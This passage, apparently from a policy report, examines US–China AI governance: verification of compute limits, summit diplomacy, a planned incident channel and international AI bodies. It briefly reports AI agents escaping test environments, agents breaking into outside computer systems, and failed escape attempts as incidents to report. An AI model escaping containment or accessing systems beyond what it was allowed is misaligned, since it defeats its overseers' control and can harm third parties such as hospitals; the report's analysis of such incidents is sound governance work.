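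*Moving beyond competition*, a larger study by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, covers 714 documents from four international bodies: 363 from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. The researchers used ChatGPT to help sort the texts by theme, then mapped which themes the bodies shared. They concluded that the bodies complement one another, and proposed cooperation on farming, education, health, the environment and cybersecurity.

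The study is weak evidence about the United States and China because China belongs to neither NATO nor the OECD, which together supplied 71% of the documents. A military alliance and a trade organisation also do different jobs, so we would expect them to complement each other. The five subjects are sensible places to begin, but four of them avoid most of the military rivalry, and the fifth, cybersecurity, is included mainly because everyone fears attacks.

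Turbov's later article draws on 1,041 documents and adds groups that include China, such as APEC and the G20. It again finds agreement on what AI rules should achieve. *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) reaches a different result for the two leading powers. Singh's team used a computer to group national AI strategies by topic. EU countries formed a cluster, as did Latin American ones, but the United States and China did not cluster with any other state.

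Singh's method has a similar weakness, because two strategies can use different words and still lead to the same safety test. A better experiment would give American and Chinese regulators the same 50 model answers and incident reports, and ask which ones they would punish, report or ignore. If they made the same choice in 45 of the 50 cases, that would be much stronger evidence of agreement than finding the word "trust" in many documents.

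### Does shared safety work leak capability?

Some shared work on testing can also help developers build more capable models. In the network's reading test, the American institute's longer instructions produced a score more than nine points higher than the British institute's instructions did. The longer instructions made the test more thorough, but a company could have used the same methods to improve its product. Bucknall and colleagues give the more famous example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their reasoning models. A good test also gives developers a target, including any who want a more dangerous model.

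The United States would probably lose more from sharing methods, because it is ahead and has more to teach. But the step-by-step instruction fits in one sentence, and researchers published it openly. Withholding it from a meeting with Chinese scientists would have protected nothing once it was online. The objection to sharing is stronger for unpublished methods that took months to develop.

Institutes can also share only part of a test. They can exchange scores without revealing their best instructions, or practise together on harmless tasks and keep the dangerous ones private. Early experiments suggest that an outside institute could run a test without seeing the questions. Each restriction protects a secret but leaves the other side with less to check, so these restrictions work best where a false result would do little damage.

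Whether rivals should share safety information depends on what the other side could immediately do with it. If OpenAI explained how its agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, a Chinese developer could fix the same weakness in its own systems but would learn little about training a stronger model. A detailed test of whether AI can help design a pathogen is riskier to share, because the questions themselves may reveal which steps are difficult and which mistakes to avoid. The United States and China would have good reason to run that test separately and tell each other only whether a model had exceeded the risk threshold.

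## Can limits on AI be checked without giving away secrets?

Exchanging test transcripts helps only with models that both sides know about. An agreement that limits AI also has to cover chips, models and uses that one side has not disclosed, and how hard those are to find depends on what the agreement forbids.

### Three rules to check

Suppose two governments ban any training run of more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Each then needs to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they have computed. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 100,000 of them would take about 145 days to reach the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts. A site with 100,000 would therefore need about 100 megawatts for its computers, and well over that with cooling,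 for almost five months. That is enough electricity for tens of thousands of homes, which is hard to hide.

Suppose developers must test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. An inspector can confirm that the developer released the model it tested by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two files. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that judging whether the test was good enough is harder, because the science of evaluating models is still young. Outsiders can also try a public chatbot themselves, but not a model that a company or an army uses only internally.

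Finally, a rule could require a human to approve any major military action, a principle that Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on in Shenzhen. An inspector checking compliance would have almost nothing to count. A model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), so it would fit in a command post. A log might show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether she understood the AI's recommendation or had time to refuse it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on detecting forbidden development and leaves bans on particular uses, such as AI in nuclear systems, to future work.

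The size limit is the easiest of these rules to check. Human approval is the hardest, but it is also the rule the two leaders have come closest to agreeing on.

### Counting chips

The most detailed plan for checking limits on AI is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND. Under this plan, inspectors have to answer four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether there are other chips that nobody declared. They need good answers to all four, because a cheat will exploit whichever question they answer worst.

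Counting chips helps inspectors find undeclared ones. TSMC makes almost all the advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. There they would count a random sample and leave cameras to catch anyone moving chips out. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence. They judged in November 2024 that willing governments could begin inspections immediately and have a register of chips within a year. The register would show how many chips a country has and where they are, but nothing about its models. The locations could help an enemy choose targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

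Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think much of the rest could be traced with more work, but that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. A forbidden run needs 100,000 chips, or 0.5% of the total. Even a register that was 99% complete would miss about 200,000, although these would help a cheat only if it controlled enough of them.

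Chips might eventually report their own location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this as new but not invasive, since nobody has to enter the building. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another machine could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away, and in August 2026 Barnett was still recommending the idea for the next generation of chips.

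Companies that rent out computing power could also report suspicious customers, as banks report suspicious payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the comparison is limited because an organisation running its own chips doesn't go through such a company.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites already in orbit can search for undeclared sites without permission, and they reveal little beyond the outside of a building. Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public study, so 10 megawatts is only a rough guide to what outsiders can find.

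Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and reading the records requires the local power company's help. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, though this estimate probably misses some, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but there are probably too many smaller sites to visit them all.

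These methods work less well against a government that is trying to hide what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult but that nobody could rule it out entirely.

### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors who find a data centre still don't know whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The chips themselves would provide the most informative evidence. Some chips can already be set to start only with approved software, and can run a program on encrypted data so that neither party sees the other's secrets. Chips with these features could sign a record of which code and data produced a model. An inspector would learn whether the record fits the rules without seeing the model's weights.

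Such a record may not be trustworthy. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security features of this kind in 2024 alone. Software updates often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other side or its suppliers had designed.

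Researchers have built parts of such a system. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the computer that trains a model sends a verifier a running record in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can change an earlier step unnoticed. The paper applies this method to a leaderboard of models, a much less adversarial setting than a treaty between rivals.

Governments could attach separate devices that both sides have examined, so that they don't have to trust the chips themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, but it does not address undeclared chips. Sensors could also measure whether a site uses more electricity than its declared work requires. Baker and colleagues think such devices could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned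 equipment, and many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart thought one design, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, could probably be ready in less than two years. External measurements also have a margin of error. With a 5% margin, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000.

### Re-running a sample

Inspectors could also check the declared work by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals during training. The inspectors choose some of these intervals, start from the state saved at the beginning of each, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the next saved state.

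If a developer has falsified a fraction f of the intervals and inspectors re-run k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 5% falsified, 60 re-runs give a 95% chance. With 1% falsified, inspectors need about 300 re-runs for the same chance. In a run of 10,000 intervals, 60 re-runs would use 0.6% of the original computing, or about three months on 1,000 chips. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false interval, but two honest runs differ slightly, so inspectors must allow some tolerance, and a clever fake might fall within it.

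Choosing intervals at random may waste effort. An earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, concentrated on the moments when the model changed most. *ReplayAudit* (2026) selects intervals using measurements from the training run and how much work each one takes to check. It deals with customers who pay someone else to adjust a model, so it is useful practice for a treaty but does not show that the method would withstand a government's efforts to defeat it.

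The re-runs need the developer's code, data and weights, which neither government would hand to a rival. Baker and colleagues propose doing them on a small cluster of computers in a guarded room. The inspecting side supplies the machines, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the doors and cables, so only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" gets out. They list building such clusters among the tasks still to do. Until that happens, re-running is promising in the laboratory but not ready for use in inspections.

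### People and spies

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and a violation is more likely to be reported when more people work on a project. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. With only 20 carefully chosen people, the chance falls to 18%. These percentages mainly illustrate the effect of team size, because real colleagues influence each other and an employee in a secret state project may fear prison.

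Inspectors could limit their questions to whether an undeclared training run took place, and avoid asking how the developer's methods work. A nervous engineer may still say more than the question requires. Interviews will also become less useful if AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a company is training.

Ordinary intelligence doesn't require the other government to consent or grant access. Satellites spotted the radar near Krasnoyarsk, and national agencies have often tipped off the IAEA, but spies found the Soviet biological programme hard to penetrate. Intelligence can also be difficult to use in public, since showing the evidence may reveal its source. A country that depends on another's spies also has to trust what those spies report.

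### Why a fixed limit wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies later models that match earlier ones after smaller training runs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by between three and sixty times a year. Even the slowest of these rates changes the task quickly:

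| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips for a 145-day run | Power, without cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 33 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 3.7 MW |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |

After two years, a cheater would need about 11,000 chips, and a site that size is at the edge of what public satellite methods can find. To rule out a hidden run, a register would have to account for all but about 0.05% of today's chips. The 5% margin of error at the large site, or 5,000 chips, would by then be enough for the whole run, since that many chips can perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, about 28 chips would be enough after two years, and no inspection system could realistically find them all.

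The limit also becomes less protective over time, even when everybody obeys it. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years a legal run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations produces a model that would have needed 4.5 × 10²⁷ at the start. The limit then no longer marks the point where models become dangerous, although it still keeps developers from even larger runs.

Negotiators could lower the limit every year. The strict limits in existing proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's proposal has the lowest limit and would also require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100s. At that level, inspectors would have to visit universities and small companies. They would see far more secrets, and more owners could object.

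Governments could also restrict research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could check compliance. Few people can now advance the frontier, and they need chips to test their ideas, so interviews and chip records would both help. AI that does research itself would make checking somewhat harder. A ban on research also demands much more than a limit on machines, since it restricts which questions scientists may study.

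The erosion may be slower for a cheat than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to just two changes, the switch to a newer type of network (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both brought larger gains at larger scales. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a small hidden project would benefit less than a large open one. But the estimate relies partly on extrapolation, so basing a treaty on it would be risky.

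Baker and colleagues conclude that no limit on a particular ability is likely to last forever. Inspections could still give governments time to understand a new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. With a satellite method that works down to 10,000 chips, they would have about 25 months if gains are threefold and about seven months if gains are sixtyfold.

### What inspectors could still miss

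Limits on training also don't restrict a dangerous model that already exists. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If someone steals such a file or a company publishes it, inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips that could run the model. Training alone produces many copies of the weights, and nobody can prove that all of them are gone, so Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a model they would later want to destroy.

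A developer might also spread one training run over many smaller sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this would make large runs harder to detect and shut down. They note that export controls would remain relevant, since the training would still need chips. This favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for large buildings.

Models can also improve after their main training. Without any new training run, a model may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed if it spends longer reasoning. Extra reasoning on a dangerous scale may still need a large data centre. If so, inspectors could watch for it there, but nobody knows how much extra reasoning would be dangerous.

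The political objection is at least as serious. Chatham House doubts that either government would currently accept outside checks on its developers, and thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Military data centres are the hardest case. If inspectors cannot enter them, a government could do the forbidden work there, and an honest government could not easily prove that it hadn't.

### Would partial detection be enough?

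Inspections can discourage cheating even if they miss some violations. If a violator gains G when it succeeds and loses L when it is caught, it can expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L). If G and L are equal, this threshold is 50%. Three independent methods that each catch 30% of violations would together catch about 66%, because 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

It is optimistic to assume that detection methods fail independently, because a small, loyal team could defeat interviews, whistleblower programmes and foreign spies at the same time. Deterrence also requires a penalty that the violator cares about, and a country that wins a decisive lead may not care about sanctions. Partial detection is therefore better suited to limits that a violator could break only slowly than to limits meant to prevent a single sudden breakthrough, where the case for relying on it is poor.

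*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a rival has to respond to cheating during a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. An agreement can last while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time a secret programme would need to reach the leader's frozen level falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

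These dates come from invented inputs, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact number of months. Gan's costs also leave out the harm from revealing secrets, and including it would shorten the agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If that is right, a pause would become harder to check as China closed the gap in chips, though China might also become more willing to sign.

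Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a building and count chips can rely less on the chips' own security. This leaves engineers with less to solve, but politicians have to negotiate the access. Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections only after decades of talks.

Some checks would not require that much trust. Barnett suggests that governments share the locations of their major AI data centres. The United States and China could each check the other's list against its own satellite pictures and trade records, and ask about any large site missing from the list, before sending any inspectors.

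## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

Since 2024, the United States and China have held a few rounds of talks, spoken twice about keeping humans in control of military decisions, and promised to set up a line for reporting serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to anything as demanding as exchanging lists of data centres. Officials have often described more than the published texts contain, and some of their claims come from only one of the two governments.

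### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint text. US officials described the exchange as candid and constructive, and said they had raised China's misuse of AI. Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. No second round took place before Biden left office.

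Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, where both governments' written accounts of the meeting say that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the clearest promise on military AI that both have put in writing. Neither government had any known plan to let a machine launch a nuclear missile, so the promise probably required little change from either. It covers only the final decision, not any AI advice that leads up to it.

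### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May. Asked at a press briefing two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

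Bessent said that month that he doubted there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were ahead, and he spoke of putting in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then rolling them out to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether the talks were about shared risks or American rules.

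Diplomats and science officials had shaped the 2024 talks, but after the Beijing summit the two countries' trade negotiators became the main coordinators on AI, according to a Reuters report cited in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis describes this as practical, because the trade teams meet often, and predicts that the talks will lean towards export controls and the governance of models. The drawback is that a tariff dispute can now delay talks about AI accidents.

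### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). It was the first under Trump, but the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. His examples included agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

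Trump took a different position in public, posting on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, released the next night and reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange was to take place by November, and the two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for "SI incidents". Trump calls AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

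China's State Council published nearly the same sentences on 26 September, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as item seven.

According to the American fact sheet, the two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but this mismatch is a reason for some caution about any more important promise that only one government has reported.

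In both texts, the channel is still to be built. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement calls for a memorandum between the armed forces "as soon as possible". If an autonomous drone strayed into a Chinese warship's path, that military link might be more useful than the AI channel, because the officers who answered it could order ships and aircraft to hold back.

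### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent's speech on 10 November raised expectations for the next meeting, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control over AI only in general terms and no specific limits on military systems.

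The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. On the same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ, he did not explain what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. Earlier that week, at the Asia-Pacific summit, he had opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

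Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima promise, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. There are two matching written accounts of the Lima promise. The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is Bessent's recollection and a general Chinese statement that is compatible with it. Bessent had no obvious reason to invent the agreement, and Xi may well have nodded at the idea, but Beijing has not published anything that the Chinese military could follow as an order.

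The promise also doesn't specify how much a human has to do. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or must confirm each strike. Suppose an AI system proposes 500 targets for a drone swarm. An officer could approve the whole attack with one order, and a human would still have been involved. Reviewing each target for two minutes would take her almost 17 hours, and few commanders would wait that long in a war.

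China's armed forces want AI for its speed, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also conceded that few concrete scenarios yet show how an AI error could start or widen a war. It would be sensible for the two countries to work through such scenarios in their dialogue, since officers could discuss an imaginary crisis without revealing their real systems.

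A more useful promise would specify which decisions it covers and require that each involve a person with the authority and time to refuse. Inspectors still couldn't verify compliance from outside, but armed forces that meant to comply would know what to train for, and a later government would find it harder to use vague wording to claim it had complied.

### How an incident channel would have to work

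The September texts provide for a channel but specify almost nothing about how to run it. To see what is missing, suppose an AI agent built by a Shanghai company breaks into an Ohio hospital's computers.

First, the company has to notice the incident and tell Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California and New York have laws requiring reports, but these go to state officials, and someone would have to pass them to Washington. On 3 December the White House and six technology companies set dates for carrying out a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and announce controls against models entering computer systems in unexpected ways, both by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers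 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps should help companies notice incidents, but none of the published milestones requires companies to report them to the government.

Even a perfect channel between governments would often deliver warnings late unless companies detected incidents sooner. In the Medicare case, Australia waited 84 days to learn of the break-in. OpenAI noticed it at some point in August, 44 to 74 days into that period, so a direct channel could have saved the remaining 10 to 40 days.

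Beijing then has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to mention. Triolo expects that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, in either country, would be one trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The two tests agree on some kinds of incident and differ on others:

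| Incident | Unauthorised access | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opens non-public files on a government health portal | Report | Probably not |
| Agents break into a company that hosts AI models | Report | Depends on the damage |
| An agent's attack shuts down a hospital | Report | Report |
| A model tries to leave its test environment and fails | Don't report | Don't report |

The last row may be the most useful warning for other developers because it comes before anyone is hurt. But a threshold low enough to include every failed escape could give the staff more routine notices than they can handle.

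The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank widely described as part of China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. Such levels could deal with the threshold problem by varying the response instead of setting one cut-off. Failed escapes might go into a quarterly summary, a break-in might require a call within a day, and a threat to nuclear command might go straight to the two leaders. Melanie Sisson of Brookings has also said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly. The levels would work only if both sides sorted incidents the same way, so they would need to practise on past cases. Washington may be wary of the proposal because American prosecutors have accused hackers of working with the ministry.

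Each side also needs people on duty day and night to answer messages, since 3 a.m. in Washington is mid-afternoon in Beijing. They must be able to read the other side's language and understand a technical report, and they need a way to confirm that a message is genuine. Triolo suggests placing technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Neither government named an office for this in its September text.

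The government sending the warning would also have to decide what to disclose. A first message about the hospital could give the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent was using, whether it was still running and how to block it. None of that would reveal the model's weights or how the company trained it. But if the agent got in through a software flaw that nobody has fixed, describing the flaw might help the hospital and also give American hackers a new tool. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

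Finally, the American office should confirm that it received the warning, alert the hospital and report back on whether the attack has stopped. It also has to decide whether to believe the explanation, because a government caught spying could use the channel to claim that an AI agent had acted on its own. The office could ask for the agent's logs, but those can be faked, so the warning would be most believable if it arrived before the hospital had noticed anything.

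Either side might also refuse to answer a call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. An AI line that technical staff used every month might survive a political crisis better than a call between ministers, because its users would already know each other, but this is a hope based on naval and scientific contacts elsewhere.

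The incentives could also be uneven. Sending a warning is somewhat embarrassing, while much of the benefit goes to the receiver. Suppose the sender loses 1 point for each warning and the receiver gains 3. If each country sends half of the warnings, each gains an average of 1 point per warning. If the United States sends 80% of them because its companies run more of the most capable agents, it loses an average of 0.2 points per warning and China gains 2.2. Now suppose the sender also gains 1 point by owning up, because the other side is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The United States then gains an average of 0.6 points per warning. These figures are invented, but they show why Washington would probably value the channel more for preventing misunderstandings than for helping Chinese network defenders.

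### How much are the talks worth?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept limits. McGuire also thought that talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. A phone line could therefore be useful even if the two countries will accept little more.

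Trump and Bessent announced two further agreements in Shenzhen, but without a text from both sides, neither clearly goes beyond what McGuire expected. The AI channel is a better test of whether he was too pessimistic, because it requires staff and procedures. The 1963 hotline entered service ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement to create it. At the same pace, the AI channel would enter service in early December 2026. But the 1963 agreement had an annex specifying the cable route and the equipment, while each September text has only one sentence about the AI channel.

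A more cynical reading is that the talks let leaders point to a dialogue while their companies and armed forces race as fast as before. Some evidence supports this. Trump announced the joint guardrails after technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so he had reason to want to look responsible. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in the same interview where he described the military promise that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

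Chinese commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). In May, Bessent had given the opposite explanation, that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead. Both explanations attribute the talks to rivalry and give little weight to shared danger.

However, the talks would be cover only if they made it easier to avoid something stricter. Trump was already rejecting new rules before the talks began, so it is hard to see what they displaced. The cynical reading would be more plausible if officials began citing the dialogue as a reason to oppose a bill in Congress, or if the channel still had no office a year after the leaders promised it. For now, the evidence fits a modest confidence-building effort better than a deception, though the effort has produced very little that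 outsiders could check.

The chip rule of 16 November shows how little the talks restrain the wider competition. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. Washington tightened them instead, yet Xi still raised AI safety with Trump in Shenzhen three days later. This suggests that he sees some value in the talks apart from chips, or that he expects a concession on chips later. If he is waiting for a concession, the safety talks are less secure than they look, because the same trade officials handle both subjects and could stop talks on one to put pressure on the other.

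The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not necessarily break Bessent's version of the promise, because an officer could order an attack and leave the drones to navigate, share targets and time the strike. A 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the United States may have promised Xi nothing beyond its existing rules. The new command will still have to write instructions for its officers. If those instructions specify which decisions a person must make, and China publishes something similar, the two armed forces will have defined the Shenzhen promise more precisely than the presidents did.

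Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their unfinished tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce will leave them less time to discuss AI. In one line of a joint statement, they could name the two offices that will run the incident channel, and neither side would have to make concessions on chips.

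## What have the international bodies for AI achieved?

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations. Most of them have no frontier models, but an American company's AI agent can still end up in their computers, as happened in Australia. Since 2023, governments have created or adapted several bodies where more countries can discuss AI.

| Body | Who belongs | What it can require | What it has produced | United States and China |
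|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Nothing | Declarations and company promises | Both signed in 2023 and 2026, only one in 2024 and 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | Nothing | Two full reports | China took part in both; the United States backed only the first |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Nothing | One report | China voted for it, the United States against |
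| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing | A summary by its chairs | Both attended |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | No duties announced | A founding agreement | China only |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Nearly 60 states | Nothing | Voluntary principles | United States only |
| REAIM summits on military AI | Countries that attend | Nothing | Voluntary principles | Neither signed in 2026 |
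| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states | Binding rules, if no member objects | A two-year mandate on autonomous weapons | Both |

### The summits and the safety report

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Carnegie Endowment thought it prudent to invite China, because wide participation can moderate competition between rival bodies.

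At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to define which risks they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks in check. This is the most demanding promise the summits have produced, but nobody can enforce it. In February 2026, days after the fourth summit, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause. The summit governments had no procedure even for asking whether this was compatible with its Seoul promise.

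In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China were among more than 80 countries that endorsed a declaration, although the head of the American delegation told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration was voluntary and required little of its signatories. The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but the increase is poor evidence of greater agreement because the focus also shifted from catastrophic risks towards economic benefits.

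The most useful product of the summits is probably the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. Around 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review the research on what advanced AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well safeguards work. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, neither of which recommends policies.

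Lawmakers seem to have used the report. At a closed meeting in July 2026, policy experts said that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. California also drew on the report for its incident-reporting rules, according to Brookings, which hosted the meeting. The remarks about China were anonymous and are hard to check, and officials who use the same categories may still judge an incident differently. But if the experts are right, the report has influenced rules in both China and the United States despite having no legal force. Nobody has shown that the summit declarations have done the same.

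### The UN panel and the vote against it

In 2024 the United States and China still supported each other's work on AI at the UN. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries with AI. Both passed without a vote, and each government co-sponsored the other's text. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the UN.

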